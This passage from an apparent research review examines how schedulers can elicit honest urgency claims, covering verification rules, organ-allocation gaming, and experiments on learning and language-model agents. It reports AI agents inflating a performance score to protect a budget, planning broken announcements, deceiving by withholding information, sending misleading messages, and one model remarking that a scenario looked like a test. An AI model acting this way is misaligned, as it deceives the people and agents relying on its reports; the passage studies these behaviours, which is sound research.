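Suppose a check exposes a false claim 90% of the time, but also condemns a true one 10% of the time. An agent with urgency 1 now tells the truth if q × F is above 0.56, and an agent with urgency 9 still claims it if q × F is below 45. Both agents are therefore honest over a wide range of q × F, but because nobody lies in that range, every agent the scheduler punishes is innocent.

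If q × F is 0.6, an honest agent loses 0.06 per urgent claim on average. If 60% of claims are checked and the penalty is 1, the agent loses 1 on 6% of its urgent claims. With checks on 1% and a penalty of 60, it loses 60 on one claim in a thousand, which is more than six times what it would have lost by waiting. Although the average loss is the same, a small operator might stop claiming urgency altogether to avoid the risk of the larger penalty. A cap on penalties protects honest agents from losses this large, but the scheduler then has to check more claims. Meir and colleagues also found that good rules are much harder to design when checks are unreliable.

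### Which claims are worth checking?

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies this question for cases such as a government that can build one hospital when several towns want it. Each town knows how much good the hospital would do there. The government can find out by paying for a study, but it can't charge the towns or fine them.

The best rule names one **favoured agent** in advance and sets a threshold. If nobody else's claim is above the threshold, the favoured agent gets the resource without a check. If somebody's is, the scheduler checks the highest claim, including the favoured agent's, and grants it if it is true. (When checks cost more for some agents than for others, the scheduler subtracts the cost from each claim before comparing them.)

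In the two-agent example, suppose A is the favoured agent. If B claims 1, A goes first. If B claims 9, the scheduler checks the claim and lets B go first if it is true. Neither agent ever goes ahead of a more urgent one, so the average yield is the full 4.5. The scheduler makes one check every four rounds, the same rate as when it checked 57% of winning claims. The rates match because, as Ben-Porath and colleagues proved, every best rule amounts to choosing at random among favoured-agent rules.

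A has no reason to lie because the scheduler ignores its claim. B has no reason to lie because a false claim always fails, but it also loses nothing by trying, so a small fine would make the rule safer. A goes first three times as often as B, but B goes first only when its urgency is 9. With these numbers, each avoids an average loss of 2.25, the same as if both were always honest.

The threshold matters more when urgency can take many values. Ben-Porath and colleagues set it at the number t\* that satisfies

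E(t) = E(max(t, t\*)) − c

Here t is the favoured agent's urgency, c is the cost of a check and E stands for the average. At t\*, the scheduler does equally well by serving the favoured agent unchecked or by checking who is more urgent. If two agents have urgencies spread evenly between 0 and 10 and c is 0.8, the threshold is 4, because the average of max(t, 4) is 5.8, which is 0.8 above the average urgency of 5.

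| Rule | Average yield minus cost of checks |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 5.00 |
| Always check the highest claim | 5.87 |
| Favoured agent, threshold of 4 | 6.08 |
| All-knowing planner | 6.67 |

The scheduler should favour an agent that is hard to check, likely to be urgent, or predictable. The first criterion gives agents a reason to make themselves hard to check. For example, a delivery company could encrypt its robots' records so that its robots go first by default.

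The rule also depends on the scheduler carrying out the checks it has promised. If every claim is true, the checks only confirm what agents have already reported, and a manager who needs to cut costs will be tempted to skip them. Once agents notice that the checks have stopped, they can start lying again.

### When the truth comes out later

Sometimes a claim can be checked only after the resource has been allocated. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, assume that the authority always learns the truth about the winner afterwards, but can then take away only part of what the winner gained. For example, a college can cancel the rest of a student's scholarship, but it can't take back the terms the student has already completed.

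An agent with low urgency will be honest only if its chance of winning with a true claim is at least its chance of winning with the highest claim, multiplied by the share of the benefit it keeps after the penalty. In the two-agent example, these chances are 3/8 and 7/8, so the penalty must take away at least 57% of the benefit. When more agents compete for one place, an honest agent with urgency 1 is less likely to win and so has less to lose by lying. The penalty must therefore be larger, taking 90% of the benefit with five agents and 98% with ten.

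If urgency can take any value in a range and the highest claim wins, no partial penalty is enough to keep claims honest. Agents with the lowest urgency have almost no chance of winning honestly, so they claim the maximum. That makes honest claims hopeless for agents with slightly higher urgency, who then do the same, and so on up the scale.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that the best remedy is to make the contest less competitive. In a small group, the scheduler accepts claims only within a limited range, such as 3 to 7 on a 10-point scale, and breaks ties at random. In a large group, it shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, adds some of the others at random, and draws the winner by lot.

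Suppose the penalty takes half of the benefit in the doorway example. An agent that claims 1 must then be at least half as likely to go first as one that claims 9. The agent that goes first has urgency 9 only 40% of the time, so the average yield is 4.2. Adding agents doesn't improve this. With ten agents, at least one has urgency 9 in 94% of rounds, and a planner who could see every agent's urgency would average 8.5, but the scheduler still averages 4.2.

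### Reputation

Reputation can act as a delayed check on an agent if lying leads others to ignore its later claims. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a supplier that tampered with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria and was then barred from further work for the US aid agency.

Suppose that once an agent's lie comes to light, the scheduler treats all its later claims as 1. Against honest partners, this halves the average loss it avoids in each round, from 2.25 to 1.125. The agent tells the truth if

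0.5 < d × 1.125 × δ / (1 − δ)

where d is the chance that the lie comes to light, and δ is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. If the agent might leave before the next round, δ is lower. When every lie comes to light, a δ of 0.31 is enough. When only one in ten does, δ must be about 0.82. A robot that is just passing through, with a δ of 0.2, will lie even if discovery is certain.

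Reputation therefore works well for pilots who declare a fuel emergency, since investigators can check the tanks. It works less well for the robot with the inhaler, because the delivery may have been urgent even if the patient recovers without using it.

It also fails if an agent can come back under a new name. The scheduler could ignore urgent claims from newcomers until they have built up a record, but then every honest newcomer loses 1.125 a round while it waits. In Engelmann and Grimm's experiment, a visible record alone did not make players significantly more honest.

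### Replacing the claim with a measurement

If claims are unreliable, an authority can stop asking for them and measure something that usually goes with urgency. The US system for allocating livers has tried this with two measurements. Transplant hospitals, known as centres, put their patients on a waiting list, and centres in the area where a donor dies have first right to the liver. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care went ahead of all others.

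The centres themselves decided whom to put in intensive care. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) relays press reports that some intensive-care patients at the University of Illinois, one of several centres in Chicago, spent weekends at home. One was reportedly having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, eventually fined the university $2 million.

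On 1 March 2002, the authorities replaced the old rules with a score based on three blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate. Intensive care no longer affected a patient's place on the list. Snyder compared the years before and after the change, using the new score to measure how sick patients had been in both periods.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recipients in intensive care, all areas | 24.4% | 13.4% |
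| Share in areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Share in areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average score of all recipients (higher is sicker) | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Score of intensive-care recipients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Score of intensive-care recipients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

After the change, far fewer liver recipients came from intensive care, even though recipients were getting sicker. The fall was steepest where centres competed for the same livers, and intensive-care patients in those areas had been relatively healthy before the change. This is what one would expect if many of the earlier admissions had been made to raise patients' priority for a liver.

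Snyder found no sign that these admissions had distorted the order in which patients received livers. If competing centres had been getting livers for healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, the reform should have raised recipients' average score most in areas with many centres. It didn't, and the estimates make a rise of more than about 0.7 points per additional centre unlikely. Each centre probably moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the exaggerations largely cancelled out, though the unneeded intensive care was still wasted.

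The comparison could have missed a distortion that was equally common everywhere. Snyder also cautions that the comparison doesn't prove competition caused the gaming, since areas with several centres may differ in other ways. But the use of intensive care dropped suddenly just as it stopped affecting priority, which is hard to explain without gaming.

### When treatment decides priority

By contrast, the US system for donor hearts tied its top priority levels more closely to treatment in October 2018, when it replaced three levels with six. The highest level now includes patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The second includes patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery that helps the heart move blood. Stable patients with a durable pump, which lets them wait at home, dropped to the fourth.

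*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared high-urgency patients before and after the change, excluding those on ECMO.

| | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump when joining the list | 15% | 33% |
| Balloon pump at transplant | 12% | 42% |
| Ventilator when joining the list | 7% | 2% |
| Median wait of recipients | 71 days | 19 days |
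| Died or became too ill for a transplant within a year | 19% | 7% |
| Survived three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

One reading is that doctors now use balloon pumps to get their patients transplants. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reviews several relevant studies. One found that patients' characteristics alone couldn't explain the new pattern of treatment. In another, patients who qualified for the second priority level with a balloon pump were about as likely to die or deteriorate as patients at the third level on high doses of heart-stimulating drugs. Doctors may therefore be choosing the pump in cases where drugs would do.

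There is also evidence against gaming. Patients with balloon pumps had similar characteristics before and after the change, but one would expect them to be healthier afterwards if doctors had begun using the pumps unnecessarily. Patients must also meet specific limits for blood pressure and blood flow, so a centre can't qualify someone just by fitting a pump. Some increase was intended, because the new rules gave hearts to more patients who already needed temporary support.

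White and colleagues think the patients were sicker after 2018, and suggest that centres became more willing to list such patients once they could expect a heart quickly. But much of their evidence for greater sickness is that more patients had balloon pumps and heart-stimulating drugs, and doctors choose these treatments. Patients joining the list had hearts that pumped about as much blood as those of earlier patients, and fewer were on ventilators. Some of the sickest may have moved to ECMO, which would have taken them out of the comparison.

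The fall in deaths doesn't settle the matter either. Patients who wait 19 days have less time to die than patients who wait 71, and White and colleagues also point to a larger supply of donor hearts and better care. Gaming could also have contributed to the fall, since adding healthier patients to a high-urgency group lowers its death rate. The study is good evidence that these patients fared better after 2018, but it is weak evidence about the cause because it didn't adjust for differences between the two groups of patients.

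Centres clearly responded to the rules, whatever their motives. In *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*, Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2025) describe how centres moved away from durable pumps, although official policy still recommends switching patients from temporary devices to durable ones where possible. By June 2025, only 80 of the 3,214 adults waiting for a heart had a durable pump.

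Centres can also ask for an exception if a patient doesn't meet the standard criteria. Exceptions made up 65% of the requests to move patients with durable pumps to the second level, and Ahn and colleagues note that patients with exceptions are generally less urgent.

One correction, approved to begin in September 2026, raises patients to the third level after six years on a durable pump and to the second after eight. Years on a pump are hard to fake, but the rule would have moved only two people if it had applied in June 2025. A score like the one for livers would reduce the role of treatment more directly. According to James and Smith, the committee that wrote the 2018 rules considered such a score but dropped it because it would take too long to develop and the devices were changing too fast.

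### How much should a treatment count?

An authority can reserve a share of the organs for treated patients and leave the rest for the others, which is a middle course between ignoring treatment and giving treated patients absolute priority. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2025) analyse this policy in *Rationing through Classification*. In their model, treatment helps patients with high need and harms those with low need, but the authority can see only who was treated.

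Suppose there are 20 organs for 100 patients, 20 with high need and 80 with low need, and each outcome has the following value to a patient.

| | Low need | High need |
|---|---|---|
| Gets an organ | 10 | 10 |
| No organ, ordinary care | 6 | 2.1 |
| No organ, intensive treatment | 3 | 2.5 |

If the planner reserves 10 organs for treated patients and only patients with high need get the treatment, each treated patient has a 1/2 chance of an organ and everyone else has a 1/8 chance. A patient with low need can expect 1/8 × 10 + 7/8 × 6 = 6.5 with ordinary care, and 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 3 = 6.5 with treatment. Such a patient gains nothing from needless treatment, but would gain if the planner reserved any more organs.

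If the planner reserves all 20 organs for treated patients, about 27 patients with low need also have the treatment. The organs go at random to the 47 treated patients, and those with high need get only 8.6 on average, instead of 10. Giving more weight to the treatment therefore leaves the neediest patients worse off. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer proved that when patients choose for themselves whether to have the treatment, the best share to reserve is always the largest one that gives patients with low need no reason to have it.

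A centre that chooses for many patients has more reason to hold back, because treating one patient needlessly takes some of the organs from its own sicker patients. With three equal centres in this example, the planner could reserve about 71% of the organs before centres gained from needless treatment. The best share to reserve falls as the number of centres rises, which fits Snyder's finding that centres used intensive care more heavily where they competed.

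Exceptions occur when a few centres control all the patients and treatment does little harm to those with low need. In some of Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer's calculations, centres then treated patients with low need and withheld treatment from some with high need, and occasionally this was the best available outcome.

The best share is also larger when needless treatment does more harm. By this reasoning, ECMO should get more weight than a balloon pump, because ECMO has serious risks, whereas doctors can insert a balloon pump through an artery near the shoulder and the patient can walk around while waiting. The risks of ECMO may now be less of a deterrent, because shorter waits mean less time on the machine. James and Smith cite a study in which the share of heart recipients who had been on ECMO rose from 1% to 4% after the 2018 change, while their death rate in the 180 days after transplant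 fell from 28.6% to 8.4%. They suggest that doctors may now be using ECMO for patients who are less ill, to improve their chances of getting a heart.

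## Do learning agents come to exaggerate their needs?

A program can learn to exaggerate even if nobody designed it to. In **reinforcement learning**, a common way of training agents, the agent tries different actions and receives a numerical reward based on how well each one turns out. The training algorithm then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. If the agent can send messages to claim a resource, the algorithm reinforces whichever messages win it, whether or not they are true.

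Suppose a robot in the two-agent example starts out claiming 1 or 9 at random, and its partner is honest. When the robot's urgency is 1, claiming 9 earns it 0.5 more on average than claiming 1, so training makes the false claim more common. The robot gains even more by claiming 9 when its urgency is 9, and may learn to do that first. If so, its claims convey some information for a while, but that information disappears as the robot learns to claim 9 when its urgency is 1 too.

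Robots keep gaining from exaggeration if the scheduler follows a fixed rule. But suppose the scheduler also learns, and its reward depends on serving the more urgent robot. Once every robot claims 9, the scheduler gains nothing by following the claims, so training no longer favours using them. Once the scheduler ignores the claims, a robot gains nothing by choosing one message over another, and the agents have reached the babbling equilibrium by trial and error.

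### Early experiments

Robots used signals to settle disputes before they could learn to exaggerate. In 2000, Richard Vaughan and colleagues described robots that decided right of way by displaying a level of "aggression". The less aggressive robot gave way. The designers chose how each robot set its level, so no robot could discover that displaying a higher level was to its advantage.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side privately valued the items at a total of 10 points. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator to score more points, and learned to plan by simulating how a conversation might continue after each possible message. Because the people had generally been honest, the imitator rated deceptive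 messages as unlikely, but a program that chose messages to score points could still use them.

In one conversation, only the two hats were worth anything to the program. It asked for the hats and all four books, then gave up the books as an apparent compromise. It scored the full 10 points, and its human partner scored 6. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of such feigned interest, though they give no rate. Because the program had access to the books' true value, its request was a misleading signal of need, though not a false statement.

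Tough bargaining worked much better against a fixed imitator, which couldn't adapt, than against people. The strongest program averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2, but only 4.6 to 4.2 against people. About 43% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal, often because the people preferred getting nothing to giving in.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained both sides together. Their agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, again with private values. In some versions, agents could send strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning and were not binding. In others, they could see each other's formal offers, which took effect if accepted.

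Selfish agents together earned 75% of the points available to them with only the free symbols, and 77% with no communication. Their messages consisted mostly of a single symbol. With formal offers as well, they earned 87%. Free symbols did help agents that were rewarded with the pair's combined score, which earned 99% with them and 95% without communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes similar failures of free messages between selfish agents in other games. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated meetings would help, because an agent could then punish a partner whose messages didn't match its offers.

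### One selfish robot in a cooperative team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested a selfish learner against listeners that couldn't adapt, and then let the listeners learn. They simulated robots on a grid in three tasks. In the coverage task, six robots earned points for entering cells that no robot had visited. A split version counted only the cells in the right-hand part of the grid. In the path-planning task, sixteen robots earned points for time spent at their own goals, and only one robot could occupy a cell at a time.

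Robots near each other exchanged messages made up of numbers, whose meaning they developed during training. The experiment had three stages:

1. The robots trained as a team, so that each learned to act in ways that raised the others' rewards as well as its own.
2. Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one robot with a selfish one, which learned to maximise only its own reward. The other robots stopped learning. In one version the selfish robot could send messages, and in another it couldn't.
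3. The rest of the team trained again in the presence of the selfish robot.

The table gives the average score per robot.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team before the selfish robot joined | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team with a silent selfish robot | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Team with a selfish robot that sent messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Team after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
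| Selfish robot, silent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish robot, sending messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Selfish robot after the team retrained | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Sending messages more than doubled the selfish robot's score in every task, at the team's expense. To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct a robot's view from the messages it sent. The decoder worked well on the team's messages but much less well on the selfish robot's. That could simply mean the selfish robot used a different code, but its messages also gave the other robots a false picture of which cells the team had covered.

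The selfish robot's reward took no account of the other robots' rewards, but it included no incentive to deceive or harm anyone. In another test, where the robots worked in physically separate areas and had nothing to compete for, the selfish robot's messages made no difference to the scores.

Retraining restored most of the team's performance and left the selfish robot worse off than when it had been silent. The coverage team still scored 60.8, slightly below the 63.2 of a fully cooperative team without messages, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The team also trained last, so the robot could not adapt in response. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to later research.

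A sender that keeps learning may find new ways to mislead. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to detect and repair false messages, but they warn that it can quickly stop working once senders adapt. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), some language-model agents tried to cross a simulated New York while others tried to steer them past advertising billboards. Over rounds of training, the travellers learned to be somewhat selective about whom they trusted, but they remained highly vulnerable to persuasion.

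### Does it pay to sound desperate?

Language models can learn begging from the human writing they are trained on, without having to discover it by trial and error. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes negotiations between two copies of GPT-4, one of which was instructed to fake desperation and beg. Begging could improve that copy's payoff by 20%. In a game about splitting $100, the second player never got more than half without such an instruction, but sometimes did when it begged. The result shows that begging worked on GPT-4, but doesn't show whether GPT-4 would beg without being told to.

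Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, found more mixed results in 1,737 negotiations between six models. The seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. Buyers told to act desperate paid 46.7 on average, while buyers with no assigned personality paid 51.0. But desperate sellers got the same price as ordinary ones, 47.5. Aggressively competitive buyers paid 46.4, so acting desperate worked no better for buyers than acting tough.

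In several 2026 tests, emotional or urgent language had little effect. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) had 17 models negotiate for users whose private information and limits they were supposed to protect. Urgent language from the other side raised the rate of breaches by only 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while instructions planted in the other side's messages raised it by 16 points. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) suggests that rephrasing a request gains little and that which model holds the resource matters more.

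*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers that begged, insulted them or refused to budge. A buyer trained for negotiation made a profit against all three. GPT-5.4, without that training, withstood begging best, scoring about 0.4 against the begging seller, 0.13 against the insulting one and roughly 0 against the stubborn one. These tests differ too much from the 2024 experiment to prove that models have become less gullible, but they give little reason to think that sounding desperate still works reliably.

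Agents can also learn to invent urgency for the other side. *EvoEmo* (2025) optimised sellers by favouring emotional strategies with higher payoffs. The sellers came to warn buyers that the price would rise unless they committed within five rounds, and some made false claims about demand.

### Do language models do what they announce?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured broken promises in six games, each with five players and ten rounds. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, saw the others' announcements, and then chose its action. An announcement counted as broken if the agent then acted differently, and the break counted as planned if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement. The experiment covered three models and about 126,000 agent-rounds. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rates of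 broken announcements when all five agents used that model.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made | 96.7%, when diners split the bill equally |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when overfishing could ruin a lake | 98.6%, when a bar was enjoyable only if under half of the group went |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made | 61.9%, when one player had to bear a cost or everyone lost |

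A model's honesty therefore depended heavily on the game. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had planned more than 90% of the breaks. But each agent had instructions to maximise its own outcome and to plan its action and announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

An agent can also break an announcement without being selfish. In the restaurant game, a diner gains by ordering an expensive meal because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 each per round. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, and so earned 2.99 each.

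When Claude and GPT agents shared a table, about 90% of their first announcements were false promises to order a cheap meal. By the fourth round, they all announced expensive meals and ordered them. They had become more honest, probably because nobody gained by making a promise that the others disregarded, but their behaviour had not improved. Llama agents tended to act on what others announced, and earned less as a result. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round while the others earned 2.62, and the gap persisted for all ten rounds.

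Shi and colleagues compared what each agent said it would do with what it did, so the rates they report measure broken commitments, not false claims of urgency. The agents had no hidden needs to exaggerate, since everyone knew the payoffs.

### Deception without instructions to deceive

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, mostly the same team, then removed the formal announcements. They had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulated settlement and talk freely. The instructions described the agents' goals as a story and didn't mention deception or strategy. The researchers classified the messages across 6,000 agent-rounds and checked the agents' private plans for an intention to deceive.

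Agents with fully aligned goals sent deceptive messages most often, at 28.65% of all messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for groups with a mixture of goals. This is surprising because agents with the same goals should have little reason to mislead each other. Part of the explanation is that competing agents talked less and hoarded resources instead. Among aligned agents, impulsive deception was also about four times as common as planned deception, so some of their deception may have been closer to careless error than to strategy.

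Competing agents showed the reverse pattern, with about four planned cases for each impulsive one. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, depending on the group, the agent sent no deceptive message and instead deceived by withholding information. An audit that checks only what agents say would miss this kind of deception. An agent that wants priority has to make a claim, but it could still stay silent about a rival's greater need.

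Fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents whose stock was low also had 1.58 times the odds of sending a message that judges labelled as misaligned. With some other choices of judges, the ratio fell to between 1.10 and 1.36 and could have been due to chance. Agents short of stock may be lying to get more, or failing to check their facts under pressure. If scarcity does encourage false messages, claims are least reliable when resources are short, which is also when the order of service matters most.

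Better information may make agents more honest. In a simulation of a shared natural resource, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that agents lied less and used up less of the resource when they had information about its current state.

When agents have to pay for what they win, they may understate how much they want it. *Do Language Models Deceive?* had several models compete in art auctions and found deception in 44% of competitive interactions, although the models were not told to deceive. The models classified their own tactics, so the 44% depends partly on their labels. Their private reasoning also differed from what they said in public. One of their tactics was pretending not to be interested, which is the opposite of exaggerating urgency and makes sense if looking keen would drive up the price.

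More deception doesn't necessarily bring better results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents made competing bids, and their measured deception rate was above 84% even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicitly permitting GPT-5 to deceive raised the density of deception in its bids from 0.64 to 0.78, but its win rate stayed below 12%.

### Lying to protect a budget

An informal experiment with GPT-5 comes closer to a false claim for resources, because the model knew the true figure. GPT-5 played the head of strategy for a company's domestic projects, which competed for money with its international projects. Each group had a $3 million budget. The model had to report a performance score, which was 71.3%, and could infer that the budget decision would favor the domestic projects only if it reported at least 90%. A run counted as deceptive if the model inflated the score.

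The experimenter varied how much money was at stake and whether the model stood to lose or gain it, with 50 runs for each amount.

| Amount at stake | Inflated the score to avoid a cut | Inflated the score to get an increase |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 28% | 2% |
| $1.5 million | 40% | 12% |
| $2 million | 44% | 14% |
| $2.5 million | 60% | 20% |
| $3 million | 64% | 20% |

GPT-5 never inflated the score when the budget wasn't going to change, or when it had no sign that the report would affect the decision. It lied more often as the stakes rose, which is consistent with an agent that dislikes lying but will lie if the gain is large enough.

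The group's starting budget must have affected how often the model lied. When the experimenter gave the domestic group $4 million and threatened to cut it to $3 million, the model lied in 26% of runs, compared with 2% when the group had $3 million and could get $4 million. The final budgets at stake were the same in both cases, so the gap between the columns can't simply mean that a group's last million dollars is worth less than its first. The model may have picked up a human tendency to mind losses more than missed gains, or it may have learned that lying to prevent harm is more excusable than lying for gain.

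This difference may matter for claims of urgency, because urgency is a loss from waiting. An agent that sees delay as a threat to its task may be more tempted to exaggerate than one that sees priority as a bonus. But the experiment used only one scenario, and its instructions gave the model a long-term goal of putting US interests first.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same gap and lied more often. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not show the gap. Better safety training could explain this, but Sonnet 4.6 often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it may behave differently in a real dispute over money.

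### How close do these experiments come to measuring urgency?

None of these studies compares how urgent an agent says its need is with how urgent it actually is. The budget experiment comes close, but a performance score is a claim about merit rather than need.

Other research compares claims with facts that only the speaker knows. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating skill, counts a statement as a lie if it invents facts or misstates private information in the agent's instructions, such as its budget. A false deadline would also count. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented alternatives to the deal they were negotiating, which can make a negotiator seem to need the deal less.

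*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) measured bluffing in a signalling game and found that the tendency to bluff ranged from 0.109 to 0.732 across models. A model's own past rate predicted its choices at least as well as game theory did. The paper corrects an earlier version in which a limit on answer length caused some models to return blank answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. Such an error could easily make a model look more or less honest than it is.

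Whether misreporting helps an agent also depends on the rule that uses its claims. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents' reported preferences with their true ones under several rules for matching them with partners. The Boston mechanism gives priority to agents that rank an option first, so an agent that honestly puts a popular option first can miss out on its second choice too. Agents that misreported under this rule got partners they preferred. Under EADA, misreporting often backfired, even where a cleverer lie should have worked.

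The two-agent example could serve as a direct test. A researcher would give each language-model agent a private urgency of 1 or 9 and count how often it claimed 9 when the true figure was 1. An honest agent would never do this, and a purely self-interested one always would. The researcher would need to run the test both with and without an instruction to maximise the agent's own score, since a model may take that instruction as permission to bluff. The results could then be compared with those from people in Engelmann and Grimm's experiment on quotas, which had a similar design.

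## What do language-model agents do when they compete for computing time?

Agents that write software have to run it to see whether it works, so when several share a computer, they have to settle who goes first. *SCARCE* gives this problem to five language-model agents. Each must rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing the original code or taking the copy apart. To do this, the agent has to run the copy, watch how it behaves, and write and test a replacement. Only one agent at a time can use the shared computer. In the basic version, each agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and a run has up to four tasks.

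An agent that wants the computer goes through these steps:

1. It declares the position it wants, how many seconds it wants (up to 300) and how many credits it bids.
2. It argues for its request.
3. It may exchange private messages with the other agents.
4. It ranks all the candidates, and a scheduler turns the agents' rankings into an order.
5. When its turn comes, it pays its own bid, whatever position it got.

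The clock stops while the agents negotiate but runs while they wait in the queue. The researchers told the agents to rank each other mainly by bid and to keep their own remaining time and credits secret.

An agent can therefore claim urgency by bidding more, which uses up credits, or by telling the other agents that its deadline is close, which uses no credits and which they can't check.

### How often did agents plead urgency?

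Three language models acting as judges sorted the agents' communication into 21 kinds of behaviour. The table shows how often eight models used three of these, as a share of negotiation rounds during one task.

| Model | Uncheckable claims | Nearest deadline first | Deadline already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 8% | 3% | none |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 30% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13% | 18% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3% | 32% | 8% |
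| Kimi K2.6 | none | 7% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | 2% | 2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 19% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% | 6% | 6% |

The first column covers any free claim that the other agents couldn't check, such as an agent that had lost on price describing its low position as a generous concession. The second covers arguments that the agent with the nearest deadline should go first. The third covers requests to go first from agents whose deadline had passed, even though the system would stop them whatever the order.

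The models differed widely, and newer ones didn't consistently plead more or less than older ones. The figures also depend on the judges, and one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was among the models tested.

Every model argued more often that the shortest job should go first, in 14% to 50% of rounds. This argument is harder to abuse, because an agent that asks for 60 seconds loses the computer after 60 seconds. An agent that needs more time therefore has a reason not to claim that its job is short, as with the short queue for low-delay data.

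Pleading a deadline sometimes worked better than bidding. The agents often revealed their remaining time despite their instructions. In one negotiation, a GLM-5.2 agent said it had to go first because it had 175.7 seconds left and needed 175. A rival that had bid 300 credits to its 250 therefore gave up first place. In another, four agents agreed to put the lowest bidder first. It had bid only 90 credits, against a top bid of 300, but it reported having about 116 seconds left for a 110-second job. If such pleas succeed, an agent can save its credits by making them.

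An agent can look desperate without lying, by requesting more time. The first agent's margin of 0.7 seconds was its remaining time minus the 175 seconds it requested. If it had requested 60 seconds, its margin would have been nearly two minutes. It may well have needed all 175 seconds, since it was about to write and compile its program, but its own claim was the only evidence the other agents had.

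No table in *SCARCE* compares the deadlines agents claimed with their true ones, so the rates above don't measure urgency inflation. The exchanges in its appendices contain no clearly invented deadlines. In one, an agent privately reasoned that it had about 293 seconds left, the same figure that another agent quoted back to it. The software tracked every agent's remaining time, so researchers could check such claims across all the rounds.

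One Opus 5 agent worked out for itself why claims of priority lose their meaning when they are free. It had tied with another agent at 300 credits, and the other agent argued that it deserved the earlier place because it had originally asked for first position. The Opus 5 agent replied that the number in the position field "costs nothing and is charged nothing". It added that if asking for first place earned priority, every agent would do best to write 1.

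### Why did some urgent agents stop bidding?

Bids use up credits, so they should be more informative than pleas. To test this, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 agents different deadlines, from 10 to 25 minutes per task, and compared the bids of agents close to their deadline with those of agents that had more time.

| Task | Average bid, urgent agents | Average bid, relaxed agents | Time requested, urgent agents | Time requested, relaxed agents |
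|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 46 | 92 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Second | 131 | 39 | 78 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Third | 70 | 225 | 70 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 | 89 seconds | 125 seconds |

In the first two tasks, agents close to their deadline bid two to three times as much as the others. In the third task, they bid less than a third as much as the others, and in the fourth, both groups bid nearly the same amount.

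The drop probably happened because an agent very close to its deadline can't finish even if it goes first. A long wait can ruin the work of an agent with five minutes left, but an agent with five seconds left loses almost nothing by waiting, so its urgency is close to zero. One agent in this position bid nothing, reasoning that a turn longer than its remaining time was worthless. The researchers think the agents had become better at judging whether they could still finish.

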